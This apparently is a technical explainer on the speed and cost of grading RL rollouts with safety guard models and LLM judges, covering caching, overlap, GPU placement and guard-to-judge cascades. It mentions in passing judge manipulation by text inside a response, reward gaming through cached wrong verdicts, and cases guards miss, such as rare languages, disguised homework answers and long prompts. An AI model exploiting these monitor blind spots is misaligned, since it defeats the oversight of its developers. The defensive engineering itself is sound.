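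When a training program sends all 1,024 calls together, no batch has to wait to fill, but the calls still queue. Sending more at once doesn't help if the grader is already busy. In Pulipaka and colleagues' test, going from two simultaneous requests to eight raised the median wait from 84 to 277 milliseconds but increased throughput only from 22 to 24 responses per second.

When a judge grades the rollouts, its longest verdict can determine when the step ends. At 63 tokens per second, a 1,000-token verdict takes 16 seconds and a 5,000-token one takes 79. Capping the judge's output limits this delay, but the program then needs a rule for rollouts whose verdicts are cut off. Some systems shorten the wait by grading finished responses while the policy is still writing others, as the Shopee LLM Team does in *Each Prompt Matters* (2025).

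### Reading the shared text once

Half of every call in the example run is the same 1,000 tokens of safety rules. A language model of the usual kind computes a token's keys and values from that token and the ones before it, never from the ones after it. Two calls that start with the same text therefore have the same keys and values for that text, whatever comes next. *Prefix caching* uses this as follows:

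1. The engine compares the start of a new call with the text it has already processed and finds the longest exact match.
2. It takes the keys and values for the matching part from memory and runs prefill only on the rest.
3. It stores the new keys and values. When memory runs out, it deletes old ones, usually those that have gone unused the longest.

The text that most calls share has to come first, so the best order is the safety rules, then the user's prompt, then the response. The engine then computes, per step,

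- the rules once, 1,000 tokens
- each prompt once per group, 128 × 300 = 38,400 tokens
- every response, 1,024 × 700 = 716,800 tokens

The total is 756,200 tokens, 63% less than the 2,048,000 without caching. Grading time should fall about as much, because Du and colleagues found a correlation of 0.987 between the number of uncached tokens and the duration of a one-token call for a 32B model. For the 8B guard, prefill would drop from 66 to 24 seconds per step, and from five and a half hours to two over the 300 steps.

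Caching saves less for a judge because it doesn't reduce the cost of output. A call to Claude Fable 5.2 costs 5.6 cents at list price, including 4 cents for output. Even if cached tokens were free, the call would cost only 18% less.

The saving depends on the order of the text and on where the calls go:

| Order of the text | Servers | Tokens computed per step | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules, prompt, response | 1 | 756,200 | 63% |
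| Prompt, rules, response | 1 | 883,200 | 57% |
| Prompt, response, rules | 1 | 1,779,200 | 13% |
| Response first | 1 | 2,048,000 | 0% |
| Rules, prompt, response | 8, each group on one server | 763,200 | 63% |
| Rules, prompt, response | 8, each group spread over all | 1,032,000 | 50% |

If the response comes before the rules, the prompts stop matching where the responses begin to differ, and the engine has to process the rules again in all 1,024 calls. A timestamp or call number at the top of the prompt has a similar effect and is easy to overlook. Guard models usually come with a fixed template, which a developer shouldn't rearrange, but the template may already suit the cache. For instance, Liu and colleagues' guard takes the instructions, the request and the response in that order.

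Each server has its own cache, so a load balancer that spreads a group over eight servers makes each of them process the same prompt. Du and colleagues avoid this by sending all of one user's requests to the same server, and a training program can likewise send all calls with the same group number to one server. Sending a group's calls close together also helps, because they can then arrive before the engine deletes their prompt from the cache to make room for others.

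When the verdict is one token, the engine can also discard the keys and values of the response, because no later call will use them. Du and colleagues' engine does this when memory is short. This and a prefill method that needs less working memory raised the longest input that Llama-3.1-8B could handle on an L4 from 24,000 to 130,000 tokens, which would be useful for grading agent trajectories. But prefix caching saves little on these trajectories. If a trajectory has 20,000 tokens, the rules and prompt make up only 6% of the call.

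The exception is a judge that goes over the same trajectory in several turns. In *SeekJudge*, Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a 9B judge that decides whether an agent has completed a task on a computer, and ran it on SGLang. In their logs, each turn reused the entire preceding request, so SGLang processed only the new tokens.

Cached keys and values are valid only for the weights that produced them. Each training update therefore invalidates the policy's cache, but a frozen guard or judge can reuse the cached keys and values for its rules throughout the run.

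### Storing whole verdicts

If the same prompt and response recur, the program can reuse the earlier verdict instead of calling the grader again. Long sampled responses almost never repeat, though. If the policy gives each token of a 700-token response an average probability of 0.9, the chance that another sample matches it exactly is 0.9⁷⁰⁰, or about 1 in 10³². At 0.99 per token, the chance is about 1 in 1,100. A 20-token refusal at 0.95 per token has a 36% chance of repeating. A cache of harm verdicts would therefore mostly save calls on short refusals, which take little compute to grade and become more common if the policy learns to refuse.

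Reusing cached grades for similar responses would produce more cache hits, but it is risky for harm grading. Changing one quantity or one chemical name can turn a useless recipe into a working one, and training would reward any harmful response similar enough to a safe one to receive its cached grade.

Verdict caching works much better when the grader checks a short answer. Chen, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *JURY-RL*, trained models on mathematics without an answer key. Each step had 128 problems with 8 rollouts each, the same size as the example run. The training program took the most common final answer in each group and checked only that one, so it made 128 checks where a harm grader would make 1,024. To check an answer, one 32B model translated the problem and answer into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, another checked the translation, and a third tried up to 16 times to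 find a proof. For comparison, the team also timed a judge, Qwen-2.5-72B, on the same 128 answers. With a 7B policy, and no answer that the cache had seen before, a step took:

| Grader | Checking time added | Whole step |
|---|---|---|
| Known correct answers | none | 100 s |
| Language-model judge | 80 s | 180 s |
| Formal verifier | 200 s | 300 s |

The cache stores each result under the problem and the final answer, so two rollouts with different working share an entry if both end in 42. It can't help at first, because each problem comes up once per pass through the data. One pass over the 7,500 training problems takes about 59 steps, so the verifier adds at least 3.3 hours before any problem comes up again. Hits become common later, as the policy repeats the same answers more often. Chen and colleagues report that the step time then falls back towards 100 seconds, but they give timings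 for the cold start and describe the later decline only in general terms.

Little of this carries over to harm grading, because the verdict depends on the whole response and there is no final answer to extract. A program also cannot grade one response and give the other seven in the group the same verdict. If the judge's time grew in proportion to the number of calls, grading all 1,024 responses would add about 640 seconds to each step, and a cache would save very little of that time.

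A stored verdict goes stale when anything that produced it changes, such as the safety rules, the grader's weights, the prompt template or the threshold for calling a response harmful. Including a version number for each in the cache key prevents the reuse of stale verdicts. Caching also preserves random mistakes. A judge that samples its reasoning may wrongly pass a response once and catch it the next time, but if the wrong verdict is cached, the policy gets the same undeserved reward every time it repeats the response. In the JURY-RL tests, only 75.9% of the answers that the language-model judge accepted were correct, so about a quarter of its stored approvals would have been wrong. Regrading a small random sample of cache hits would show how often the cache repeats such mistakes.

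### Several criteria or responses in one call

Safety rules usually cover several kinds of harm. Suppose the 1,000 tokens of rules consist of five categories of 200 tokens each. The judge can check all five in one call or take one category per call, and with prefix caching the input per step is:

| Design | Tokens computed per step |
|---|---|
| One call, all categories first | 756,200 |
| Five calls, category after the response | 1,779,200 |
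| Five calls, category before the prompt | 3,777,000 |

A single call uses the least compute, but if a developer wants separate verdicts, moving the category to the end saves processing more than half of the input. This is the only case where the response should come before the rules, because the five calls can then share it. With separate calls, a judge that reasons also writes five sets of reasoning instead of one, which usually takes more compute than the extra input.

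Liu and colleagues' 8B guard already answers three questions in one call: whether the request is harmful, whether the response is harmful, and whether the response is a refusal. It took 57 milliseconds, while CoLaGuard, a similar guard without the refusal label, took 59. Their F1 scores for harmful responses were 81.6% and 81.7%. Adding the refusal label doesn't seem to have made the guard slower or noticeably less accurate, although the two guards also differ in their training.

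A judge can also grade all eight responses in a group together. Each call then contains the rules, the prompt and 5,600 tokens of responses. With the rules cached, the input is 756,200 tokens per step, the same as with separate calls and a working prefix cache. Grouping therefore saves nothing for a guard, but it can reduce a judge's output. If Fable 5.2 wrote 2,500 tokens about the whole group instead of 1,000 about each response, a step would cost about $20 at list price, down from $57.

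The risk is that the verdicts affect one another. A mildly harmful response may look safe next to seven worse ones, and text in one response that manipulates the judge could change the grades of the whole group. Such errors would be especially damaging in GRPO, which trains the model on the differences within a group.

The closest evidence comes from Wan and colleagues, who tested how well an 8B judge reads screenshots of an agent's work. They picked 123 cases in which a single screenshot settled whether the agent had succeeded, and always included that screenshot. As they added more screenshots from the same trajectory, the judge's F1 fell from 68% to 61%. Precision fell from 56% to 45%, meaning the judge accepted more failed attempts. Noise images with the same number of tokens caused no such drop, so the competing content caused it rather than length alone.

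The result is a good reason to test joint grading before using it in training, though it may not carry over to harm grading. It comes from screenshots of one task rather than eight answers to one prompt, and a mistake about task success doesn't show in which direction a harm judge would err. A developer can grade a few hundred rollouts separately and then in groups, shuffle the order within each group, and count how many verdicts change.

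## When grading slows training, and where to run the grader

A grader slows training only when the weight update has to wait for it. A large judge may add almost no time to a step if it runs while the policy is still generating, but a small judge can delay every step if its provider limits calls per minute.

### Step time with and without overlap

When the training program generates all the rollouts, then grades them, and then updates the weights, the three times add up:

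step time = generation + grading + update

The program can instead send each rollout to the grader as soon as the policy finishes it. Most of the grading then overlaps with generation, and only the part that outlasts generation counts:

step time = generation + (time of the last grade − time of the last rollout) + update

The part in brackets is the *exposed* grading time. It never quite reaches zero, because the last rollout needs a grade too.

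Suppose the example run uses a judge whose provider accepts 200 requests a minute. Sending all 1,024 calls takes 307 seconds, or about 5 minutes, and sending 10% of them takes about 31 seconds. Suppose also that

- generation takes 240 seconds, with the first rollouts finishing after 40 seconds and the rest following at an even rate
- the update takes 60 seconds
- the judge returns each verdict after 20 seconds
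- the 8B guard, with prefix caching, needs 24 seconds for all 1,024 rollouts

| Grader | Step time in sequence | Step time with overlap |
|---|---|---|
| 8B guard, all rollouts | 324 s | 300 s |
| Judge, all rollouts | 627 s | 427 s |
| Judge, 10% of rollouts | 351 s | 320 s |

The last row leaves out the time of the first-stage grader that picks the 10%.

When the judge grades every rollout, about five need grading per second, but the provider accepts just over three. A queue builds up throughout generation, and the last verdict arrives 127 seconds after the last rollout. When the judge grades only 10% of the rollouts, there is no queue, so grading adds only the 20 seconds of the final call. Grading every rollout would also add only 20 seconds if the policy wrote longer responses and generation took 10 minutes, because the rollouts would finish slowly enough for the provider to keep up.

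### Finding what a run is waiting for

The quickest way to test whether grading slows training is to replace the grader with a function that immediately returns random scores, run a few steps, and discard the weights. The drop in step time is the most that any faster grader could save. Constant scores could spoil the test because some training programs skip groups whose scores are all equal, and would then skip the update.

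If exposed grading takes up a share s of the step time, removing it speeds up training by a factor of 1 / (1 − s). At 7%, the speedup is 1.08×, which hardly justifies a week of engineering work. At 44%, the 72B judge's share in the JURY-RL timings, the speedup is 1.8×.

When faster grading would save time, a log of individual grader calls helps to find the cause of the delay. For each rollout, it should record when the policy finished, when the call went out, when the verdict came back, and how many attempts the call took. A long wait before the call goes out points to a rate limit or too few graders. A long call points to lengthy reasoning or an overloaded server, and repeated attempts usually mean that the provider is rejecting calls.

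If the training program limits how many grading calls it runs at once, the effect can look like a provider's rate limit. At 20 seconds per call, the program needs about 67 calls in progress to use an allowance of 200 a minute. With a limit of 32, it can send only 96 a minute. Many providers also limit tokens per minute, and at 200 calls a minute the example would use 400,000 input tokens a minute.

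Some of the time that a profiler assigns to grading may be spent on work that takes equally long whatever the size of the grader. In *Each Prompt Matters*, the Shopee LLM Team found that converting the policy's output from token IDs to text, which must happen before the reward model can score it, took up to 20–30% of the pipeline's total time. Spreading this conversion over several CPU processes made training 1.16 times as fast.

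### Why measured runs disagree

Gao, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *RollPacker*, profiled a run with the same number of rollouts per step as the example, 128 prompts with 8 responses each. The run used a 14-billion-parameter policy, a 7-billion-parameter judge and 32 Nvidia H800 GPUs. Generation took 71% of the step, the update 22% and grading 7%. When the team trained on programming tasks instead and graded answers by running the code, grading took 13%, so the language model was the faster grader.

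Generation took so long because of a few very long responses. Three-quarters of the responses had at most about 1,100 tokens, but the longest reached the 16,000-token limit, and the update could not start until they were finished. Overlapped grading suits this pattern because the grader can finish most of its work while the policy is still generating the last few responses.

The 7% would not stay at 7% if generation became faster. RollPacker, the system that Gao and colleagues built, starts 25% more prompts and responses than it needs, keeps the ones that finish first, and saves the prompts with long responses for a separate step. Once this had shortened generation, the team compared grading after generation with grading during it:

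| Policy and response limit | Speedup from overlap | Cut in step time |
|---|---|---|
| 7B, 8,000 tokens | 1.48× | 32% |
| 14B, 16,000 tokens | 1.35× | 26% |
| 32B, 32,000 tokens | 1.18× | 15% |

Grading must have taken at least 32% of the step in the first case. These runs mixed mathematics, programming and judged questions, and some programs ran until they hit a 30-second time limit, so the judge accounts for only part of the grading time. Still, a team that speeds up generation should measure its grading time again.

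Qin, He and colleagues (2025) report in *Seer* that generation took 84%, 63% and 87% of the time in three large runs. Only the 63% run used a language-model judge, and its other 37% went to updating the model and copying the new weights. Grading isn't counted separately because it ran alongside generation. The run with the judge also had the shortest responses, averaging 7,615 tokens, against 22,386 and 38,959 in the others. These figures are therefore little help in estimating how long grading took, but they show how much time is available for grading to run alongside generation without slowing training.

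A very different case comes from Li, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *RubricEM*, who trained an 8B agent to search the web and write research reports. Each step had 32 questions with 8 trajectories each. The judge was Gemini-3-Flash, which the team called over the internet in two rounds:

1. For each question, one call compared the eight trajectories and wrote scoring criteria, which made 32 calls.
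2. For each trajectory, one call scored all the criteria, usually 8 to 15 of them, which made 256 calls.

The two rounds took about 5 minutes per step and partly overlapped with weight updates. The whole run took 20 days for 1,432 steps, or about 20 minutes per step including all interruptions.

The team started with four machines of eight H100 GPUs each and cut this to two after a week because API limits were slowing the run. Keeping all four for the remaining 13 days would have used another 4,992 GPU-hours, or about $15,000 at $3 an hour. The extra machines don't seem to have helped much in that first week. The team's shorter comparison runs, which used two machines throughout, took about 17 to 19 minutes per step.

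The judge may not have been the only cause. The agents also searched through APIs, making up to 10 tool calls per trajectory, or up to 2,560 per step, compared with 288 calls to the judge. Li and colleagues blame API limits without singling out the judge. A team with the same problem should count its calls by type before paying for a higher judge limit.

Scoring all the criteria in one call saves a lot of time under a rate limit. At 200 requests a minute, 256 scoring calls take a little over a minute to send. Making a separate call for each of 8 to 15 criteria would take 10 to 19 minutes. Joint scoring also saves money, because the program sends each long trajectory only once. Li and colleagues estimate that their judge cost 60–70% less than that of DR Tulu, an earlier project that scored each criterion separately. The two projects used different models at different prices, so the estimate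 doesn't isolate the effect of joint scoring.

Their program retries a failed call up to five times. If scoring still fails, it uses a score for the final answer alone. A harm reward needs a similar fallback, which should never treat a missing verdict as "safe". Otherwise, the policy would get its easiest rewards whenever the provider was busy.

For a team that runs its own judge, a rough comparison of writing work explains most of the differences between these runs. It multiplies each model's active parameters by the number of tokens it writes. In the example, an 8B policy writes 700 tokens and a judge with 37 billion active parameters writes 1,000:

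(37 × 1,000) / (8 × 700) = 6.6

The judge would need between six and seven times as many GPUs as the policy to keep pace. If the policy reasoned for 10,000 tokens and the judge graded only the final answer, the judge would need 0.46 times as many GPUs as the policy. These estimates leave out reading time and differences in batching, but they show why the same judge can slow the training of a chat model and hardly affect that of a reasoning model. A guard that outputs a one-token verdict adds very little delay in either case. These ratios don't apply when a rate limit sets the pace. Under a limit of 200 requests a minute, a fast judge takes as long to grade a large batch as a slow one.

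### Reserving GPUs for the grader

The simplest arrangement is to give the grader its own GPUs. Its weights stay loaded, its prefix cache persists from one step to the next, and it can't take memory from the policy. However, those GPUs are idle most of the time.

Gao and colleagues note in the RollPacker paper that training systems often reserve a fixed share of their GPUs for the judge, for example 25%. They found that a GPU running a 7B judge used only 22.6% of its processing capacity on average, because responses reached it in small batches. Many of the same researchers found even lower use for agents in *ROLLART* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025). They trained Qwen3-8B on software engineering tasks with 28 H800 GPUs for generation and 4 for a 7B judge, and the judge's GPUs used 7.4% of their capacity.

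The figure is low partly because grading takes up little of an agent's training step. In a profile of the same kind of training, a step took 366 seconds on average. Generation took 54% of that time, the update 23%, and starting the agents' software environments 15%, which leaves at most 8% for grading and everything else. When environments failed, the average rose to 513 seconds, and a faster judge would not have reduced that delay.

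Low utilization is not always worth fixing. In the example, the 8B guard runs for 24 seconds of each 300-second step, so its GPU is busy 8% of the time. The full run of 300 steps takes 25 hours. At $3 an hour, the guard's GPU costs $75, and about $6 of that pays for grading. If the policy uses 32 GPUs, they cost $2,400. Moving the guard elsewhere could save most of the $75, but the engineering time could easily cost more than that.

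The calculation changes when the judge needs many GPUs. If grading overlaps with generation, the judge needs enough of them to grade rollouts about as fast as they finish. At the vLLM speeds given earlier, a 14B judge would need about 250 seconds per step on one GPU. The rollouts finish over a span of 200 seconds, so two GPUs would keep up. A third would be mostly idle, although reading longer prompts could use some of its spare time.

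### Grading each response as it finishes

Overlapping grading with rollout generation requires few changes to a training program. The program sends each rollout to the grader when it ends, collects the scores as they come in, and computes the advantages once it has all the scores for a group. The grader can run on its own GPUs, share the policy's GPUs, or be called through an API.

Grading each response as it finishes saves more time when grading takes up a larger share of the training step. The Shopee LLM Team used this method to train a model with hundreds of billions of parameters on 256 H100 GPUs, with responses of up to 32,000 tokens. It cut the time of the reward stage by about 85%, but raised the overall speedup only from 1.16x to 1.17x. Step time fell by less than 1%, so grading can have taken only about 1% of the step before the change. The gains of 18% to 48% in the RollPacker tests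 came from runs where generation was already much shorter.

Some grading methods make it harder to overlap grading with generation. If one call grades a whole group, as in the joint grading described earlier, it can't start until the slowest of the eight responses is complete. Li and colleagues' scoring criteria have the same drawback, because the judge derives them by comparing all eight trajectories. A harm judge with fixed safety rules can start on any response without waiting for the others.

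### Sharing GPUs with the policy

Decoding leaves much of the arithmetic capacity of the policy's GPUs idle, and a grader that mostly processes input can use it. RollPacker therefore runs its grader and the policy at the same time on the same GPUs, using Nvidia's Multi-Process Service (MPS), which lets several programs share a GPU's processors. In a test with a 7B policy, steps ran up to 1.25 times as fast as when the two shared the GPUs without MPS.

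Memory is harder to share, because the policy uses it for the KV cache and a 7B judge takes up another 14 GB at two bytes per weight. RollPacker keeps most of the judge's layers in the computer's main memory and copies each one to the GPU just before the judge uses it. For the longest responses, at least half of the judge's weights have to stay off the GPU. Copying one layer while computing another made grading up to 1.4 times as fast as doing the two in turn.

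Gao and colleagues warn that MPS does not guarantee error isolation, so a crash in the judge could also stop the policy's generation. In ROLLART, they also argue against running the judge on the generation GPUs, because the judge and the policy compete for memory and slow each other down when many calls arrive together. The two papers are easier to reconcile if sharing GPUs suits a small judge with short verdicts, but neither tests a large one. A judge with hundreds of billions of parameters would leave little memory for the policy.

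A less delicate way to share GPUs is for the policy and the guard to take turns. After generation, the program loads a copy of the guard onto each of the policy's GPUs, grades the whole batch and unloads the guard. With 32 GPUs, the 24 seconds of guard work in the example would take under a second, plus the time to load the weights. Grading no longer overlaps with generation, but the guard needs no reserved GPUs, which is a good trade when the grader is this quick.

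### Renting graders on demand

A frozen grader's verdict doesn't depend on earlier calls, so any copy can handle any call. A cloud platform can therefore start copies when calls arrive and remove them when the calls stop. Providers call this a *serverless* service because the customer doesn't manage the servers.

In the ROLLART tests, Gao and colleagues trained three 8B agents on mathematics tasks at the same time, on 16 H800 GPUs and with a 7B judge. Both setups used eight GPUs for updates and differed in what they did with the other eight:

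| | GPUs for generation | Judge | Judge GPU utilization | Generation and grading per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local judge | 4 | 4 reserved GPUs | 6% | 158 s |
| Serverless judge | 8 | outside platform | 88% | 77 s |

The time fell by half, but the serverless setup also had twice as many GPUs for generation, which alone could have cut the time from 158 seconds to about 79. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from giving idle judge GPUs to the policy. The comparison also favors the serverless setup because it used the outside platform's GPUs in addition to the 16. Gao and colleagues used their company's own platform, so the result doesn't show what an outside customer would pay for the same service.

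Network delay is small. Sending a trajectory of up to 5.2 MB to the platform took 0.01 seconds on average and 2.1 seconds at most. Starting a new copy of a large judge can take much longer because the platform first has to load its weights. If a run has long pauses between batches, the developer may have to pay to keep one copy ready.

If a reserved GPU would be busy for a share u of the time, renting one by the second is cheaper as long as its hourly rate is less than 1/u times the reserved rate. At 8% utilization, the rented GPU could cost up to 12 times as much per hour and still be cheaper. At 60%, the limit falls to about 1.7 times. A commercial judge API also charges only for use, with a price per token, but its rate limit can cancel out the savings, as Li and colleagues found.

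### Judging an agent while it works

A trajectory can take many minutes, and waiting until it ends to start the judge wastes time the judge could use to process the earlier steps. The policy's GPUs also sit idle while an agent waits for a web page to load or a program to finish.

Wan and colleagues use these gaps for their 9B judge of computer-use agents. After every action, the judge writes a short description of what changed on the screen and identifies the button or field the agent used. Neither task depends on what the agent does later, so the judge can do both while the next action runs. When the trajectory ends, the judge only has to read its notes, look again at selected screenshots, and give a final verdict.

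The team trained an 8B agent both ways and measured the time per round of interaction. Most of the time listed as overhead in the table is spent waiting for the judge.

| Tasks | Overhead, judging at the end | Overhead, judging during the trajectory |
|---|---|---|
| Web browser | 24.1 s | 8.1 s |
| Presentation software | 20.6 s | 9.4 s |
| Operating system | 10.2 s | 6.2 s |
| Average | 18.3 s | 7.9 s |

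The average round time fell by 17%, from 58.5 to 48.8 seconds. The training program does very little of the work. It sends each screenshot and action as soon as it has them, in any order, and the judge's server puts them in sequence.

A harm judge could work the same way, noting which files an agent opened or which messages it sent and leaving the verdict until the end. Giving final grades to early steps is riskier. Li and colleagues tested something close to this by scoring 265 research trajectories twice, once in full and once with the final answer removed. The scores for the earlier stages agreed exactly in 89.9% of 2,045 judgments. But those scores measured the quality of planning and research, and whether a step is harmful can depend much more on what follows. For example, downloading a customer list is ordinary office work unless the agent then emails it to a stranger.

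### Training on late grades

If the grades still arrive too late, the program can generate the next batch while the judge grades the previous one, and update the weights when the grades come in. By then, the policy has changed since it wrote the graded rollouts. The grades are still correct, because the text is the same, but the policy may no longer write such text.

Algorithms such as GRPO partly correct for this with a ratio, which they compute for each token:

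ρ = probability under the current policy / probability under the policy that wrote it

They also limit how far a single batch can move the policy, usually by ignoring a token once ρ has moved too far in the direction the grade pushes it. Suppose the limit is 20% and a token in a harmful response has fallen in probability from 0.5 to 0.3 since the rollout was generated. The ratio is 0.6, which is below 0.8, so the token no longer affects the update. Older rollouts lose more of their tokens this way, even though the judge took just as long to grade them.

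Qin and colleagues give further reasons why many teams avoid old rollouts. Training on them can produce a worse model and make errors harder to trace and reproduce. Short responses also finish first and can crowd out long ones in the early batches. This would be a particular problem in harm training. Refusals are short, so a program that trains on whatever arrives first would get too many of them and too few long, detailed answers, which include many of the most harmful ones. RollPacker also keeps the first responses to finish, so it carries the same risk even though it uses only the current policy. Its accuracy on mathematics, programming and question answering did not suffer, but those tasks involve few refusals.

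The ROLLART tests give an idea of how much delay is useful. Gao and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B on a mixture of agent tasks. Training on rollouts from the previous step reached a target score 1.52 times as fast as a well-optimized system that always waited. They also varied the maximum age of a rollout from one policy version to six, discarding anything older. Allowing more than one version made steps at most 1.22 times as fast. Compared with a maximum of one, a maximum of two raised the score faster at first but took slightly longer to reach the target. None of the tasks concerned harm, and the time saved came from running generation and updates at the same time, not from avoiding the wait for a slow judge. A limit of one version still seems a sensible place to start.

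A program can also delay only part of the training. Li and colleagues train an agent to do research and also to write notes on its past attempts for later use. Grades for the notes may arrive one step late, but the main update always uses rollouts from the current step.

However, delaying the judge's grades doesn't remove its rate limit. In the example, letting the judge finish during the next step would cut the step time from 427 to 307 seconds but no further, because every step still needs 1,024 calls at 200 a minute. Sending the judge 10% of the rollouts gives a step time of 320 seconds without any delay.

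## Designing a cascade from a small guard model to a large judge

The timings above assumed that a first stage sends 10% of rollouts to the judge. In a real cascade, both that share and the mistakes left in the final grades depend on the first stage, the rule for choosing which rollouts to send, and the rule's thresholds.

### The cost per rollout

Let c₁ be the cost of the first stage per rollout, c₂ the cost of a judge call, and e the *escalation rate*, the share of rollouts that the first stage passes to the judge. The expected cost per rollout is

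c₁ + e × c₂

Judging everything costs c₂, so the cascade is cheaper as long as

e < 1 − c₁/c₂

With the 8B guard at 32 TFLOP, the large judge at 222 TFLOP and an escalation rate of 10%, the cascade uses 32 + 0.1 × 222, or about 54 TFLOP. This is about a quarter of the compute needed to send everything to the large judge. The cascade saves compute at any escalation rate below 86%.

The guard accounts for 59% of the 54 TFLOP, so halving the escalation rate would save only 11 TFLOP. A smaller first stage could save more. With the 1B guard, which uses 4 TFLOP, the cascade could escalate almost 23% of rollouts to the judge for the same total. With a probe that reuses the policy's own hidden states, which adds almost no compute, it could escalate 24%. A weaker first stage may need to escalate more rollouts because it is unsure or wrong more often.

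*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a cascade at Anthropic with the same pattern of compute use. Its first stage uses about a third as much compute per call as its second and passes on about 10% of traffic, so it accounts for 77% of the total compute.

The savings also depend on whether the developer is counting dollars, operations or time. A call to the 8B guard costs about $0.00005 and a call to Claude Fable 5.2 costs $0.056, so the cascade is cheaper at any escalation rate below 99.9%. A 10% escalation rate would cut the cost of grading the 300-step run from $17,200 to about $1,740. But if the judge is gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, which needs 31 TFLOP per call, putting the 8B guard in front of it can never save operations. It could still save time, because the judge is slow to generate its reasoning.

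A developer should set c₂ to the average compute the judge uses on the cases it receives. If the judge writes 2,000 tokens about a hard case and 1,000 about an ordinary one, a call on a hard case takes 296 TFLOP, and the cascade takes 62 TFLOP rather than 54.

### When a second grade helps

The judge changes a verdict only when it disagrees with the guard. Accuracy rises if the judge corrects an error and falls if it overturns a correct verdict. When both are wrong, the call to the judge uses compute without correcting the error.

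Bouchard (2026), in *Is Escalation Worth It?*, derives how much a confidence score improves on choosing the same number of cases at random. For a two-stage cascade, the average gain in accuracy over all escalation rates is

π₁(1 − π₁)(A₁ − ½) − π₂(1 − π₂)(A₂ − ½)

Here π₁ and π₂ are the accuracies of the guard and the judge. A₁ is the probability that the guard's confidence is higher on a case the guard gets right than on one it gets wrong. A₂ is the probability that the guard's confidence is higher on a case the judge gets right than on one the judge gets wrong. If A₁ or A₂ is 0.5, the guard's confidence carries no information about whether the corresponding model is right.

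Suppose the guard is right 90% of the time, the judge 95%, and A₁ is 0.8. If the judge's mistakes are unrelated to the guard's confidence, A₂ is 0.5 and the average gain is 2.7 percentage points. If the same cases tend to be hard for both and A₂ is 0.7, the gain drops to 1.75 points. The guard's confidence predicts its mistakes equally well in both examples, but in the second the cascade sends the judge more cases that the judge gets wrong.

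*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tested cascades from a cheap grader to language-model judges and found the two kinds of grader "wrong in the same places", as its subtitle puts it. On seven of the paper's test sets, a cascade still matched the best language-model judge for 5.6% to 46.8% of the judge's cost.

Adding a third grader between the guard and the judge seems unlikely to help. Bouchard built cascades from a pool of eight models and tested them on five benchmarks of mathematics, general knowledge and programming, with nine ways of measuring confidence. Two-model cascades beat the best single model at the same budget by 2.1 to 8.2 points on average. Allowing more models brought no average gain in 118 of 135 comparisons, and never more than 0.43 points. None of the benchmarks concerned harm. However, a third grader would also need its own threshold, and choosing one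 takes more labeled data.

### Four escalation rules

A developer can choose the judge's cases in at least four ways. The thresholds here are only examples:

- Escalate middling scores, such as harm scores between 0.2 and 0.8.
- Escalate everything that a deliberately oversensitive first stage flags, such as any score of 0.05 or more.
- Train a *router*, a small model that predicts whether the judge would correct the guard, and escalate when it gives a probability of at least 0.3.
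- Escalate text that is unlike the guard's training data. One way to measure this is the distance between the text's hidden state in the guard and the average hidden state of familiar examples. The table scales the distance so that 99% of familiar text lies below 1.

In the following invented example, the guard calls a rollout harmful at a score of 0.5 or more.

| Rollout | Guard's verdict | Harm score | Router | Distance | Rules that escalate it |
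|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short refusal | Right | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.3 | None |
| Openly harmful instructions | Right | 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.4 | Oversensitive |
| Ordinary answer about medicine doses | Right | 0.30 | 0.08 | 0.4 | Middling, oversensitive |
| Chemistry answer with too much detail | Wrong | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.5 | Middling, oversensitive, router |
| Violent scene in a crime novel | Wrong | 0.92 | 0.40 | 0.6 | Oversensitive, router |
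| Fraud advice in polite business language | Wrong | 0.12 | 0.35 | 0.6 | Oversensitive, router |
| Harmful answer in a rare language | Wrong | 0.02 | 0.10 | 2.1 | Distance |
| Harmful answer that looks like homework help | Wrong | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.5 | None |

If the judge is always right, the middling rule corrects one of the five mistakes with two calls to the judge. The oversensitive rule corrects three mistakes with five calls, and the router corrects the same three with only three calls. The distance rule corrects one mistake that the others miss. No rule escalates the last case, where the guard is confidently wrong about familiar-looking text, so finding such mistakes requires a separate check.

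The middling rule is the simplest, because it needs only the guard's score. It protects against mistakes that the guard makes when it is unsure, so it works badly if the guard is often wrong and confident. Minko, Sadiekh and Kokuykin (2026), in *GLiNER Guard*, put a 147-million-parameter classifier in front of an 8B guard and escalated every case on which the classifier's confidence was below a threshold. They tested the cascade on PolyGuard, a multilingual safety benchmark:

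| Grader | Responses sent to the 8B guard | F1 on responses |
|---|---|---|
| Small classifier alone | 0% | 49.1% |
| Cascade, threshold 0.95 | 35% | 65.0% |
| Cascade, threshold 0.99 | 58% | 70.2% |
| 8B guard alone | 100% | 79.2% |

Even with a threshold of 0.99, the cascade scored 9 points below the 8B guard. It would also have saved little time in this setup. With requests handled one at a time, the classifier took 0.020 seconds and the 8B guard 0.051, so the cascade would average 0.050 seconds per response. Batching would favor the classifier but would not recover the lost accuracy. Minko and colleagues recommend also escalating cases that are hard because of their form. The classifier was weakest on long outputs, languages other than English, and responses as opposed to prompts.

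The first stage can be oversensitive and flag many harmless rollouts, because the judge clears them before they affect the reward. Each flagged rollout requires one judge call. But the judge doesn't grade the rollouts that the first stage passes, so the cascade misses every harmful rollout the first stage misses, plus any that the first stage flags and the judge wrongly clears.

Nagireddy, Ghosh and colleagues (2024), in *When in Doubt, Cascade*, measured both effects with two 110-million-parameter detectors of social bias. The first flagged 82.4% of harmless texts in a set of about 10,000, largely because it didn't distinguish using a slur from quoting one to criticize it. A second detector, trained on that distinction, checked every text the first had flagged. The false-positive rate fell to 32.7%, while the share of harmful texts missed rose from 5.0% to 8.3%. If the detectors' misses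 were independent, the cascade would have missed 8.9%, so the two models seem to have missed mostly different texts. The second detector alone missed only 4.1%, so requiring both detectors to flag a text is a poor choice if missing harm is the main worry, unless the first stage catches nearly all harmful texts.

The distance rule protects against unreliable scores on text unlike the guard's training data. For example, in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) trained a probe on short prompts to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. It missed 10% of short attacks but 88% of attacks hidden in very long prompts. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general model given written instructions, missed 6% of the long ones. A rule that sent every long prompt to Flash would have caught most of what the probe missed.

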